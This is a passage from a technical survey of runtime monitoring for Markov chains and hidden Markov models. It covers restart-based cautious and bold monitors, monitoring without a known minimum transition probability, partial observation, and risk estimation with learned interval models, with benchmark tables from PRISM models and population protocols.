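where τ is the bound on the mixing time. This is Hoeffding's margin with t/(9τ) observations instead of t. In a lending model with 171 hidden states, Henzinger and colleagues used a cautious bound of about 170,590 steps, so 1.5 million observations count for as much as a single independent one.

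After about 700 million steps, the estimate had nearly converged to the true value, but the interval still ran from −1 to 1 and so excluded nothing. Henzinger and colleagues calculate that reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 4 billion observations for the difference between the share of all applicants who belong to A and get a loan and the share who belong to B and get one. For demographic parity, which also requires dividing each share by the size of its group, it would take about a trillion. At a million observations a day, the first would take 11 years and the second more than 2,700. They expect that estimating the ratios directly and using tighter bounds on the mixing time would greatly reduce the number of observations. Halving τ would halve the number needed for the same margin.

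## What can be guaranteed if the bound is unknown but the system can be restarted?

The bank has only one lending history, but many other systems can be restarted. People reload a web page that hangs, and programmers restart randomised algorithms that take too long. *Markov Chains with Rewinding* (2026) describes restarting such algorithms as a folklore way to turn a good average running time into a time limit that the algorithm meets with high probability, and also lists uses in sampling and cryptography. Esparza and colleagues apply restarts to temporal specifications. After each step, their monitor either lets the run continue or sends the system back to its start, without reporting whether the current run satisfies the specification.

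Let p_φ be the probability that a run satisfies the specification φ. If p_φ is positive, then with probability 1 the monitor must restart the system only finitely often and the run after the last restart must satisfy φ. The monitor isn't given p_min, p_φ or the number of states, but it must be able to detect when the current run revisits a state.

This is easy for some specifications. For G ¬jam, the monitor restarts the robot at every jam, and eventually a run never jams. For F dock, it can allow the first run one step, the second run two steps and so on, until the robot docks. GF dock is harder, because no finite trace can show that a run satisfies or violates it.

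### Why the monitor can manage without the bound

The new aim allows the monitor any finite number of mistakes, and nobody has to know when it has made the last one. In *Prediction with eventual almost sure guarantees*, Wu and Santhanam (2020) prove that a predictor can be right from some point on, with probability 1, if the possible systems form a growing sequence of suitable classes. For each class and each permitted error probability, there must be a fixed number of observations after which the probability of any further mistake is no higher than the permitted one.

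Finite Markov chains fit this pattern. Let class i contain the chains with at most i states and no positive transition probability below 1/i. Within one class, a run length fixed in advance is enough, as in the method of Brazdil and colleagues. Every finite chain belongs to some class and to all later ones, so a predictor that keeps raising i will eventually reach a class that contains the system's chain.

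Without p_min, any announcement that that point has come could be wrong, because there may be an exit too rare to have appeared yet. No verdict can therefore have a stated error probability.

A monitor that restarts the system cannot undo a wrong verdict, because the aborted run is lost, whereas a monitor that only reports can correct itself at the next step. Even with an endless supply of new runs, a monitor that aborts too readily could discard every good one. Each run therefore needs some fixed chance of satisfying the specification without ever looking bad enough to abort.

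### The cautious monitor

The simplest monitor that meets this condition restarts the system at the first bad candidate. Esparza and colleagues call it the cautious monitor and prove in two parts that it works.

First, almost every run that violates the specification produces a bad candidate, because the run enters a bad bottom component and its candidate eventually becomes that component.

Second, a run has a positive probability of satisfying the specification and never producing a bad candidate. Because p_φ is positive, the system can reach a good bottom component B. For some Rabin pair (I, J), B contains an automaton state from I and none from J. A path can reach a state of B with an automaton state from I without visiting any state twice, and then take a shortest route back to a state it has already visited. This return produces the first candidate, which is good because it lies inside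 B and contains the state from I. The path then makes further loops through the rest of B, and each new candidate contains the previous one, so all of them are good. Once the candidate is the whole of B, it never changes. This path is finite and each of its moves has a positive probability, so the path has some positive probability q.

Every new run thus has a chance of at least q of being the last, whatever happened before. The chance of more than k restarts is at most (1 − q)^(k+1), which tends to zero as k grows. The last run never shows a bad candidate, and almost every violating run shows one, so the last run satisfies the specification with probability 1.

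The guarantee allows many unnecessary restarts. In the two-way chain, every run satisfies GF dock with probability 1, so the robot needs no restarts. But the cautious monitor aborts a run as soon as the robot goes from lift to jam and back before it has returned from the lift to the hall. A run avoids a restart only if the robot's first move from the hall leads to the dock and its first move from the lift leads to the hall. The probability of this is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, so the monitor restarts the robot 100 times on average.

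Esparza and colleagues give an example in which the number grows exponentially. A database thread must acquire n locks in turn. Each attempt succeeds, fails and leaves the thread where it was, or leads to a deadlock. A single failure makes the thread's current state a bad candidate, because the state has led back to itself, so the cautious monitor restarts the thread. The thread avoids a restart only if it acquires every lock at the first attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, this happens with probability 1/2ⁿ, and they show that the monitor needs at least 2ⁿ steps on average before its last restart.

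For 40 locks, that means about 1.1 trillion restarts. If the probability of deadlock at each attempt is 0.01, about 45% of runs would acquire all the locks without intervention, so a monitor built with full knowledge of the chain would restart 1.2 times on average. The delay here therefore comes from the monitor, unlike in the chain mentioned earlier, where even an operator who knows everything needs 2ⁿ steps because of the system itself.

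One remedy is for the monitor to store every state and move it has seen across all runs, and to restart only when the current run is in a bad bottom component of this combined graph. Once a thread has got past a lock, later failures at that lock no longer cause a restart. Esparza and colleagues accept that this method is correct but object to its memory use. They add that runs in many real systems are short and seldom meet the same states, so the stored graph helps little. The method also requires the monitor to recognise states from one run to the next.

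### The bold monitor

The bold monitor waits for more evidence. It restarts only when the current candidate is bad and has reached the rising threshold used earlier to limit the summed error. For the i-th candidate since the last restart, the threshold is

α · (i − log₂ ε), with α at least −1/log₂(1 − p_min).

This version still needs p_min. Like the alarm described earlier, it stops almost every violating run and at most a fraction ε of the satisfying ones. Each run is therefore the last with probability at least p_φ(1 − ε), and the expected number of restarts is at most

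1/(p_φ(1 − ε)).

This bound is on the number of runs, including the last, so the expected number of restarts is at most the bound minus one. No monitor can average fewer than 1/p_φ − 1 restarts, since it has to abort almost every violating run. For the 40 locks and ε = 0.1, the bold monitor restarts at most 1.5 times on average, compared with the best possible 1.2. The size of the system does not appear in the bound.

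The bold monitor leaves the system in bad components for longer. In the separate chain, a robot that starts in the lift can never dock. The cautious monitor restarts it after two steps. With p_min = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the bold monitor waits for a strength of 528, which takes 1,058 steps. In the two-way chain, however, the longer wait reduces the expected number of restarts from 100 to at most about 0.01.

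### Raising the threshold without knowing p_min

The bold monitor needs p_min only to choose α. Esparza and colleagues remove this need by using αⱼ for the j-th run, where the sequence α₁, α₂, … never decreases and grows without limit. Whatever the true p_min is, αⱼ is large enough from some run j_min onwards.

Earlier runs may have thresholds that are too low, in which case the monitor may abort too many good runs. This costs only restarts. A run that the monitor never aborts satisfies the specification with probability 1 under any value of α, because in a bad component the strength would pass every threshold. From run j_min onwards, each run is the last with probability at least p_φ(1 − ε). The expected number of restarts is therefore at most

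j_min + 1/(p_φ(1 − ε)).

The operator can choose how fast α grows. The table shows j_min for the two schedules that Esparza and colleagues compare.

| True p_min | α needed | j_min if αⱼ = j | j_min if αⱼ = 2ʲ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 69 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 693 | 10 |
| 0.000001 | 693,147 | 693,147 | 20 |

Doubling αⱼ with each restart can make the expected number of steps infinite. Suppose 80% of runs violate the specification. The monitor has to abort all of these, and aborting the j-th run takes at least αⱼ steps. Each further restart is about 0.8 times as likely as the one before, but with αⱼ = 2ʲ the minimum number of steps to abort a run doubles. The minimum contribution to the average therefore grows by a factor of about 1.6 each time, and the sum diverges. In this example, the monitor still stops restarting after a finite time with probability 1. The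 expected number of steps is infinite whenever at least half of all runs violate the specification.

With αⱼ = j, the contributions shrink in the end, because j grows more slowly than 0.8ʲ falls. The expected number of steps is then finite for every chain and every positive p_φ. Esparza and colleagues compare their bound on it with the bound for a known p_min. The two share a factor that depends on the number of states and the largest component, and that is exponential in the latter. What remains is α/(p_φ(1 − ε)) if p_min is known and, with αⱼ = j,

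1/p_min² + 1/(p_min · p_φ(1 − ε)) + 1/(p_φ(1 − ε))²

if it isn't. For p_min = 0.01, p_φ = 0.5 and ε = 0.5, these come to about 276 and 10,416, so not knowing p_min makes the bound about 38 times larger.

Schedules between these two are possible. Esparza and Grande (2023), in *Black-box Testing Liveness Properties of Partially Observable Stochastic Systems*, analyse the same choice for a restart strategy that uses only the system's outputs, and prove that for every exponentially growing schedule there is a chain on which the expected number of steps is infinite. Among schedules of the form jᶜ, a larger c suits systems whose runs take a long time to show how they will end, and a smaller c suits systems in which satisfying runs are rare. An operator who doesn't know whether either condition holds has no reason to prefer one value of c to another.

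### What the benchmarks show

In the 2020 version of the work, Esparza and colleagues tested both monitors on PRISM models, with ε = 0.5 and only five repetitions. On the Bluetooth model, which has 143,291 states and a satisfaction probability of 0.20, the cautious monitor averaged 9.0 restarts and the bold one 6.6. This is weak evidence of a difference, because with p_φ = 0.2 even a perfect monitor's number of restarts has a standard deviation of about 4.5, so an average over five repetitions has a standard error of about 2. The other models provide even less evidence, since neither monitor restarted on two of them and the averages on the third were 0.8 and 0.6.

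The published 2021 version reruns the comparison with 100 repetitions, and the difference on the Bluetooth model disappears. The table gives the average number of restarts. The second cautious monitor waits until a bad candidate has strength 10, and the bold monitor uses ε = 0.1. A dash means the monitor did not finish within two hours.

| Model | p_φ | Best possible | Cautious | Cautious, strength 10 | Bold |
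|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAND circuit | 0.15 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| Bluetooth | 0.20 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| Scale | 0.50 | 1.0 | 2,033 | 0.97 | 1.3 |
| Crowds protocol | unknown | unknown | 0.98 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gridworld | 0.91 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.09 | – |
| Gridworld, negated formula | 0.09 | 9.9 | – | – | – |
| Herman's protocol | 1.00 | 0 | – | – | 0 |

Averages below the best possible value are due to chance. On the Bluetooth model, the monitors restart about equally often, but the bold one takes 4,637 steps to reach its last restart, compared with 2,105 for the cautious one.

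The "scale" model, an artificial chain of 121 states, resembles the locks. A run must pass through ten states in a row, and at every step it leaves its current state with probability 1/2. The cautious monitor needs about 2,000 restarts when one would be enough, but it takes fewer steps in total than the bold monitor (6,131 against 14,528) because its aborted runs are short. The cautious monitor is the better choice here if a restart takes no more effort than a step, as in some simulations, but much the worse one if each restart means carrying a robot back to the hall.

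Gridworld and Herman's protocol show how each monitor fails. On gridworld, about one run in ten ends in a huge bad component, and the bold monitor would have to visit every state in it many times before restarting. On Herman's protocol every run is good, but the cautious monitor aborts runs about 1,500 times a minute because of false candidates along the way. The 2020 version had reported no restarts for either monitor on these two models.

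The bold monitor knew p_min in all of these experiments, so they do not measure how well the schedules without p_min work in practice.

### What the user never learns

With probability 1 there is a last restart, but the trace doesn't show which restart is the last. The experimenters could end a trial once the candidate was a good bottom component, because no restart can follow. The user of an unknown system can't check whether the candidate is one. A robot that has docked for a month since its last restart may be in the one-way chain with an exit probability of one in a million, in which case the monitor will eventually restart it again. Fischer points out that the restarting monitor doesn't measure how likely the current trace is to lead to a satisfying run. He offers his confidence score to fill this gap, but the score requires p_min.

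As a practical rule, Esparza and Grande suggest running the system for a fixed time and, if the last restart was long ago, keeping the current run as the probable answer. This is sensible, but "long ago" can't be given a specific value, for the same reason that no visit count is enough when c is unknown.

The user also never learns whether the guarantee applies. In the one-way chain, p_φ is 0 for GF dock, so the monitor restarts the robot forever. Even after a thousand restarts, the user can't tell this case from one in which satisfying runs are possible but rare.

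Research on learning confirms that restarts do not replace the bound. In *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024) let an agent learn a policy over many episodes that all begin in the same state. The agent needs these resets because it may enter a part of the system that it can't leave. They measure regret, the total by which the learned policies' satisfaction probabilities fall short of the best possible one. Regret over K episodes grows only in proportion to √K, so the average shortfall per episode tends to zero at a known rate, and the user can stop once it is small enough. To guarantee this for all LTL formulas, they assume that p_min is known, which lets the agent learn the graph of possible transitions. They attribute the impossibility result for learning LTL mainly to not knowing p_min.

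### Which systems can start again

The proofs assume that every restart returns the system to the same starting conditions and that the new run doesn't depend on the old ones. A simulation meets both assumptions, but a physical robot may not, since a jam can bend the lift door and make the next jam more likely. The database thread is a borderline case, because other threads keep working while it restarts. Esparza and colleagues call their example strongly idealised and assume that the chance of getting a lock depends only on the thread's current state.

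Some systems cannot be returned to their starting state. An aircraft can't be reset in mid-flight, and a bank can't take back the loans it has granted. A program can restart its own process, but it can't undo the messages or payments it has already sent.

A restart may not repair the violation. GF dock depends only on what happens in the long run, so a robot that docks infinitely often in its last run satisfies it over its whole working life, including all aborted runs. The same holds for FG ¬jam. A restart cannot repair a violation of G ¬jam, because the robot has already jammed, even if the last run is free of jams. If a single jam can injure someone, limiting the jams to finitely many is not enough, and the owner needs a monitor that acts before the jam. For "every request eventually gets an answer", the outcome depends on whether the server keeps its open requests after a restart, because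 any it loses stay unanswered however well the last run goes.

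## What if the monitor sees only part of the state?

Every method so far that identifies a bottom component has to recognise when the run returns to a state. An outside observer often can't do this. Suppose the robot's owner sees only a light that is on whenever the robot is at its dock. The hall, the lift and the jam then look the same.

A monitor that treated "on" and "off" as the system's states would give wrong verdicts even in simple cases. In the one-way chain, the robot docks for a while, enters the lift and never returns. The recorded moves still lead from "on" to "off" and back, so the monitor groups the two into a single candidate. Its verdict on GF dock stays true forever, although the run violates the formula.

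A known p_min doesn't help either. Suppose the light has come on at every second step, 500 times so far. A robot that always goes back and forth between hall and dock would produce this record. So would a robot with a hidden trip counter that sends it into the lift for good after the 500th docking. Each counter value is a separate state and every transition has probability 1, so this second robot satisfies any p_min. The record has probability 1 under both robots, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. The same would be true after a million dockings if the counter's limit were a million.

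A limit on the number of states would rule out long counters. For four states, p_min = 0.01 and a 1% error, the run-length formula of Perez and colleagues gave 4.2 billion steps. The monitor could wait that long and then watch the light for another 4.2 billion steps. With probability at least 98%, the run enters a bottom component by the end of the first period and visits all of that component's states during the second. In that case, the light comes on during the second period exactly if the run satisfies GF dock. The hidden-state monitors of Henzinger and colleagues rely on a bound on the mixing time instead, but they estimate averages and give no verdict on formulas like GF dock.

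### When the engineer knows the model

A hidden Markov model is a Markov chain whose states are visible only through their outputs. If the engineer knows the model, the monitor can work out how likely each state is. Kiefer and Sistla (2016), in *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains*, describe how. For each state s, the monitor stores w(s), the probability that the model produces the outputs so far and is now in s. When the next output arrives, the new value for a state t that has this output is

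Σ w(s) · P(s, t), summed over all s,

and the new value for every other state is 0.

Suppose the robot reports only "moving" in the hall or the lift and "still" at the dock or in a jam. It follows the separate chain, except that it stays at the dock for another step with probability 1/2 and in a jam with probability 3/4. It reports "moving" once and then "still" ten times. The nine repeats of "still" are 1.5⁹, or about 38, times as likely in a jam as at the dock. In the known model, one run in ten starts in the lift, so the probability that the robot is now jammed is about 81%. If the probability of staying were the same in both places, the two halves of the building would produce the same reports with the same probabilities, and no monitor could distinguish them.

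A summary of Sistla's research project, *Efficient Monitoring Techniques for Safety Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes two measures of a monitor's quality. Acceptance accuracy is the probability that the monitor raises no alarm on a run that satisfies the specification. Rejection accuracy is the probability that the monitor raises an alarm on a run that violates the specification.

Kiefer and Sistla call a system monitorable if some monitor can bring both accuracies arbitrarily close to 1. They split the model into one that generates only the violating runs and one that generates only the satisfying runs. The monitor must then determine which of these two known models produced a single sequence of outputs. It can do this with arbitrarily small error if and only if some set of infinite output sequences has probability 1 in one model and 0 in the other. For the robot, one such set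 consists of the sequences in which "still" periods average four steps, because at the dock they average only two.

Two models can differ and still fail this test. Suppose each outputs *a* for a while and then *b* forever, and only the probability of switching differs. Each run switches only once, so watching it after the switch provides no further evidence. Kiefer and Sistla prove that one can decide in polynomial time whether a system is monitorable, which corrects an earlier paper's claim that the problem is undecidable. Deciding whether a single monitor can have both accuracies equal to 1 is PSPACE-complete, so researchers don't expect a fast general method.

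They also build monitors, one of which raises the alarm when the outputs so far are at least, say, 100 times as likely in the violating model as in the satisfying one. The alarm is raised with probability 1 on violating runs and at most 1% on satisfying runs. The 1% bound covers the whole run because both models are fixed in advance, unlike the induced chain in Fischer's score. If the robot starts in the lift, the alarm takes roughly 45 steps on average, whereas a monitor that saw the full state would need one.

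Another of Kiefer and Sistla's monitors reads a fixed number of outputs and chooses the more likely model. Their formula for that number is very conservative. For two systems that output *a* with probability 0.6 and 0.4 respectively, it requires 24,416 outputs for a 1% error, although about 130 would be enough.

For GF dock, a monitor can also use timeouts. Suppose the model shows that a robot on a satisfying run returns to the dock within 100 steps with probability at least 1/2, wherever it is. The monitor can then allow 800 steps for the first docking, 900 for the second and so on. The chance of a false alarm is at most 1/2⁸ for the first docking, 1/2⁹ for the second and so on, which adds up to less than 1%, and every run that stops docking sets off the alarm. Fischer contrasts his monitor, which scores the individual trace, with earlier ones that give a yes-or-no verdict and this kind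 of guarantee over all runs together.

### Why an unknown model is harder

Without a model, nobody can say how long a timeout should be. This affects the strong monitors that Sistla and Srinivas studied in 2008, which raise an alarm on almost every violating run and have a positive probability of raising no alarm on a satisfying run. Esparza and colleagues explain that such monitors exist for every LTL formula if the hidden Markov model is known.

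Strong monitors fail for GF dock if they see only part of the state. If a robot never docks, a strong monitor must raise the alarm at some point, say after 1,000 steps. Suppose a second robot stays away for 1,000 steps, docks once, and repeats this forever. Its first 1,000 outputs are the same as the first robot's, so the monitor raises the alarm on every run, although every run satisfies GF dock.

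This argument assumes that the monitor always reacts the same way to the same outputs. Chadha, Sistla and Viswanathan study monitors that toss coins in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of Randomization in Finite State Monitors*. For FG dock, a monitor can toss a coin at every step the robot spends away from the dock and raise the alarm on heads. A satisfying run spends a finite number of steps, k, away from the dock, so it avoids the alarm with probability 1/2ᵏ, while a violating run spends infinitely many steps away and avoids it with probability 0.

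Chadha and colleagues require the monitor to work on every sequence of outputs. They prove that this is possible only for almost safety properties, which are countable unions of safety properties. FG dock is an almost safety property because it is the union of "docked from step 1 on", "docked from step 2 on" and so on. GF dock is not, because for any coin-tossing monitor one can construct a sequence in which the robot stays away until the alarm has gone off with probability 1/2, docks, stays away until the chance that the alarm has not gone off halves again, and so on. The robot docks infinitely often, so GF dock holds, but the alarm goes off with probability 1.

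The gaps between dockings may have to grow quickly in such a sequence, and a finite Markov chain almost never produces gaps like that. So a method that relies on the system being finite can still succeed.

### A restart rule that needs only outputs

Esparza and Grande found a strategy for systems that can be restarted. A tester uses it to look for a run that violates the specification, observing only which basic statements in the formula are true at each step. If the specification is FG ¬jam, for example, the tester looks for a run with infinitely many jams and sees only whether the robot is jammed.

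The strategy depends on a function f. After the n-th restart, with the first start counted as a restart, it runs the system in blocks of 2f(n) steps. At the end of each block, it looks at everything since the restart. If the second half contains no jam, it restarts the system. With f(n) = n and n = 2, the blocks have four steps. Here is a run with jams at steps 3 and 7 only:

| Steps since the restart | Second half | Jam in the second half? | Decision |
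|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | steps 3–4 | yes, at step 3 | continue |
| 8 | steps 5–8 | yes, at step 7 | continue |
| 12 | steps 7–12 | yes, at step 7 | continue |
| 16 | steps 9–16 | no | restart |

The next run has blocks of six steps.

For other specifications, the strategy follows a deterministic Rabin automaton that accepts the violating runs. The automaton reads only the visible labels, so the strategy can track the automaton's state even though the system's state is hidden. The strategy continues if, for some Rabin pair (I, J), the second half of the run so far contains a state from I and none from J. Checking this requires only the current step number and the last step at which a state from each set occurred. The memory therefore grows only logarithmically with the length of the run, whereas the monitors of Esparza and colleagues may have to store every state visited.

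A run whose last jam comes at step t fails a check soon after step 2t, so the strategy aborts every run that stops jamming. A run that keeps jamming may also fail, but this becomes less likely over time. After 1,000 steps, only a gap of about 500 steps without a jam can cause a restart, and in a finite chain the probability of a gap shrinks exponentially with its length.

The strategy works if and only if f is unbounded. If f never exceeds some number b, the strategy fails for a robot that must drive through a corridor of more than 2b sections before reaching a lift that jams again and again. Every run violates the specification, but the strategy always restarts before the first jam. If f takes arbitrarily large values, then for any given finite system, some blocks are eventually long enough.

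### How long the search takes

Esparza and Grande use two numbers to measure how quickly a run's outcome becomes clear. A run makes progress by reaching a bottom component or, if it is already in one, by reaching a state that shows what kind of component it is, such as a jam. The progress radius R is the smallest number of steps within which progress is possible from every state. The progress probability P is the smallest probability, over all states, of making progress within R steps.

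On a run that can always still reach a violating component, the chance of a mistaken n-th restart is at most

3(1 − P)^(⌊f(n)/R⌋ − 1).

Let v be the probability that a run violates the specification. Once f(n) is large enough that this bound is below 1/2, each new run has a probability of at least v/2 of being the last.

In the one-way chain, every run eventually jams forever, so v = 1. A robot at the dock reaches the lift in two steps with probability 0.01, so R = 2 and P = 0.01. With f(n) = n, the bound falls below 1/2 only after about 360 restarts, but the strategy makes about six restarts on average, which take about 60 steps in total.

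Exponentially growing block lengths can make the expected number of steps before the last restart infinite, as can exponentially growing thresholds in the bold monitor. With f(n) = 1.1ⁿ, this happens when v is below 1/11, because the blocks then grow faster than the chance of a further restart shrinks.

For f(n) = nᶜ with a fixed c, the expected number of steps is at most of order

(R/P)^(1 + 1/c) + 1/v^(c + 1).

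The table shows the value of this expression for two kinds of system.

| System | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress, common violations (R/P = 10,000, v = 0.5) | 100 million | 1 million | 215,000 |
| Faster progress, rare violations (R/P = 100, v = 0.01) | 20,000 | 1 million | 100 million |

The bound also omits constant factors that grow quickly with c. Esparza and Grande prove that for each c there is a family of chains on which no strategy without knowledge of the system achieves a better order of growth.

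### Results on benchmarks and population protocols

Esparza and Grande repeated the earlier restart experiments on PRISM models. The table gives the average number of steps before the last restart. The last two columns are for monitors that see the full state, with the bold monitor using ε = 0.1 and the cautious monitor waiting for strength 10. A dash means the monitor did not finish.

| Model | States | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | Bold | Cautious |
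|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAND circuit | 70 million | 31,246 | 18,827 | 32,777 | 10,583 | 6,900 |
| Bluetooth | 143,291 | 4,428 | 4,548 | 7,615 | 4,637 | 2,425 |
| Scale | 121 | 116 | 75 | 179 | 14,528 | 3,670 |
| Crowds protocol | 10 million | 44 | 61 | 99 | 199 | 101 |
| Herman's protocol | 500,000 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Gridworld | 309,327 | 486 | 404 | 293 | – | 26,361 |
| Gridworld, negated formula | 309,327 | 171,219 | 152,127 | 579,896 | – | – |

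The strategy often needs fewer steps than the monitors that see more of the state. It is about 50 times faster on the scale model and up to 90 times faster on the gridworld, but about two to three times slower than the cautious monitor on the NAND circuit and the Bluetooth model. It also handled a gridworld with about 500 million states in 4 to 8 million steps. Esparza and Grande attribute part of the difference to the growing blocks, which adapt to the size of the system. Unlike the bold monitor, the strategy also does not need to explore a whole component, because it only checks whether the required event has occurred recently.

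They then tested population protocols, in which many identical agents try to answer a question about their starting state. A protocol is correct if the agents eventually agree on the right answer and keep it. For comparison they used Peregrine, a verification tool for such protocols.

In a faulty version of the "average and conquer" protocol, the strategy found a violation after an average of 13,645 steps with c = 1 and 181,746 with c = 2, while Peregrine ran out of time. In a faulty majority protocol, the strategy needed 872 and 4,763 steps respectively, and Peregrine also found the fault.

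On the correct version of average and conquer, Peregrine again ran out of time, and the strategy reached its limit of 250 restarts without finding a violation. The published result is "true", but this is not a proof. With c = 2, 250 restarts take at least 10.48 million steps, and the reported average is 10,485,163, so the average mostly reflects the restart limit. For a correct majority protocol, which Peregrine verified, Esparza and Grande searched instead for a run that reaches consensus. This can take exponentially many steps, and the strategy needed 4.3 million with c = 1 and 11.9 million with c = 2.

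### Monitoring a single run from its outputs

The same rule can monitor a system that can't be restarted. The monitor applies the rule to the specification itself, with a fixed block length, and raises an alarm when the strategy would restart. If the engineer knows R and P, the bound on mistaken restarts also limits false alarms. For R = 2 and P = 0.01, setting f to 1,138 keeps the chance of a false alarm on a satisfying run below 1%, and almost every violating run sets off the alarm. But R and P are hard to know for a system whose states are hidden.

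If they are unknown, the monitor can draw the block length at random from all positive integers. For any finite system, there is a positive probability that the drawn length suits the system. This coin-tossing monitor is therefore strong even for GF dock, although its acceptance accuracy may be tiny and nobody can calculate it.

Neither version measures how well the current trace supports a verdict. Fischer's score does, but it requires the full state, and he leaves partial information to future work. The robot with the hidden counter shows that a score based on partial information would need an assumption beyond p_min, such as a limit on the number of hidden states.

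Outputs can also be wrong or arrive in the wrong order, as messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes do. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) presents a logic for reasoning about monitors whose input events may be lost, repeated, swapped or corrupted. The logic contains no probabilities, but it can express which properties a given kind of noise leaves unchanged. Noise that affects only finitely many events can't change whether a sequence satisfies GF dock. But a single false report of a jam makes a monitor for G ¬jam reject a run in which the robot never jams.

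## Can a model learned from past runs guide the monitor?

Kiefer and Sistla's monitors can judge a run from its outputs because they are given a hidden Markov model of the system. A manufacturer with records of many earlier runs can try to learn such a model instead. Monitors with learned models mostly estimate short-term risk, such as the probability of a jam within the next ten steps, rather than judge whether the run satisfies GF dock. Probabilities estimated from data can be good enough for these predictions because they cover a limited number of steps.

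### From observations to a risk

*Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) gives the example of an aircraft on its final approach while a maintenance vehicle may be crossing the runway. The vehicle is on the right, in the middle or on the left. A camera system reports the vehicle's position, but not always correctly.

The monitor keeps a belief, which is the probability of each state given the reports so far. It updates the belief with the forward algorithm, which computes the same weights w(s) as Kiefer and Sistla's monitors and divides them by their sum. Suppose the vehicle was certainly on the right one step ago and has since either stayed there or moved to the middle, each with probability 1/2. The camera now reports "middle".

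| Position | Probability before the report | Probability of the report "middle" | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 4/13 |
| middle | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 9/13 |

The model also gives each state a risk, for example the probability of a collision within a fixed number of steps. If the risk is 2% with the vehicle on the right and 20% with the vehicle in the middle, the current risk is 4/13 × 2% + 9/13 × 20%, or about 14%. The monitor raises an alarm when the current risk exceeds a chosen threshold.

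Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues had already used the forward algorithm in *Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (2011) to fill the gaps left in a log when a monitor skips events to save computing time. They run the hidden Markov model in step with the specification's automaton and track the probability of each pair of model and automaton states. Their case study simulates a Mars rover's software and requires every command to eventually succeed without failing first. In their example model, a dispatched command has a 0.93 probability of reaching the state that reports an outcome, and that outcome has a 0.97 probability of being a success. If the monitor misses a single event right after a dispatch, the probability that the command has succeeded is therefore 0.93 × 0.97, or about 0.90.

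Stoller and colleagues propose learning the model from complete logs with standard algorithms. The user must choose the number of hidden states, and the algorithm may return a model that is better than all similar ones but not the best overall.

### Choices without probabilities

We may not know how often the driver of the vehicle decides to wait. Junges and colleagues therefore leave such choices nondeterministic, meaning the model lists the options without assigning probabilities to them. The system is then a Markov decision process in which the driver, rather than a learning agent, picks the actions. The monitor reports the highest risk that could result from any way the driver might choose.

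This makes state estimation much harder, because each combination of choices leads to a different belief. The monitor can ignore every belief that is a weighted average of others, since its risk can't exceed the highest of theirs. But Junges and colleagues construct models with 2n + 1 states in which 2ⁿ beliefs remain after three observations. In these models, 2n of the states form n pairs, and the system is in each pair with probability 1/n. For each pair separately, unseen choices determine which of the two states the system would be in. With 20 pairs, the model has 41 states and the monitor must track more than a million beliefs.

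They also prove that the monitor sometimes can't safely drop any of these beliefs, because later observations could make any one of them the riskiest. Rounding small probabilities down to zero doesn't work either. In one of their examples, a monitor that discards a state with probability 1/4 would assign probability zero to the next observation.

In their alternative, which doesn't use beliefs, the monitor makes one copy of the model for each observation so far, and every move leads from one copy to the next. From a state in the last copy, the process moves to "violation" with a probability equal to that state's risk, and otherwise to "no violation". Whenever the process reaches a state that doesn't match the observation for that step, it goes back to the start. It can therefore finish only by following a path that matches all the observations, so the probability of ending in "violation"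 is the risk given those observations. A model checker can find the choices that maximise this probability in time polynomial in the size of the model and the length of the trace.

Junges and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 traces per model, with a one-second limit for each risk estimate. On an airport model with 20,232 states, tracking beliefs exceeded the limit on all 50 traces within the first 100 observations, while the copying method completed all 50 up to 500 observations. On a model of two robots with 377,101 states, tracking beliefs completed all 50 traces and the copying method completed 45. The difficulty of tracking beliefs thus depends less on the model's size than on how many states the observations leave possible. The copying method, however, uses more memory as the trace gets longer.

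### Learning an interval for each probability

Junges and colleagues assume that the model is given. The simplest way to learn one is to estimate its transition probabilities from the observed frequencies, as in the induced chain, but these estimates are unreliable for states that rarely appear in the records.

Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, learn an interval for each probability instead. They adapt a rule from Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*. Each transition starts with a wide interval [L, U], such as [0.0001, 0.9999], and a strength n, which states how many observations the interval should count for. If the new data contain N departures from a state, k of them by this transition, the new bounds are

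(n·L + k)/(n + N) and (n·U + k)/(n + N).

The rule keeps two strengths, which start at 5 and 10 in Suilen and colleagues' experiments. It uses the larger one if the new frequencies lie within the current intervals and the smaller one otherwise, so surprising data count for slightly more. It then adds N to both.

Suppose the robot leaves the hall 100 times and goes to the lift on two of them. The interval for the probability of this move becomes [0.018, 0.109]. After another 900 departures, 18 of them to the lift, the interval narrows to [0.020, 0.030].

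An interval model represents all the hidden Markov models whose probabilities lie within its intervals, and the monitor reports the highest risk among them. Skurka and colleagues give the example of a state that shows blue and leads to a harmless state with probability 0.7 to 0.9 or to a bad state with probability 0.1 to 0.3. The harmless and bad states both show orange. After blue and then orange, the system is in the bad state with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, so the monitor reports 0.3.

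For longer traces, they treat the choice of a probability within each interval as nondeterministic and apply the copying method. Each copy of a state has its own intervals, so the calculation can assume different probabilities for the same move at different steps, which can only raise the reported risk.

The reported risk is certain to be at least the true risk if every true probability lies in its interval. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) notes that the learning rule doesn't ensure that they do. The intervals converge to the true probabilities as the data grow, but they narrow faster than the random error in the data shrinks. For example, suppose a move has probability 0.1 and the rule processes 10,000 departures at once. The interval is then about 0.001 wide, while the observed frequency has a standard error of 0.003. The interval contains the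 true value only about 12% of the time and lies entirely below the true value about 39% of the time.

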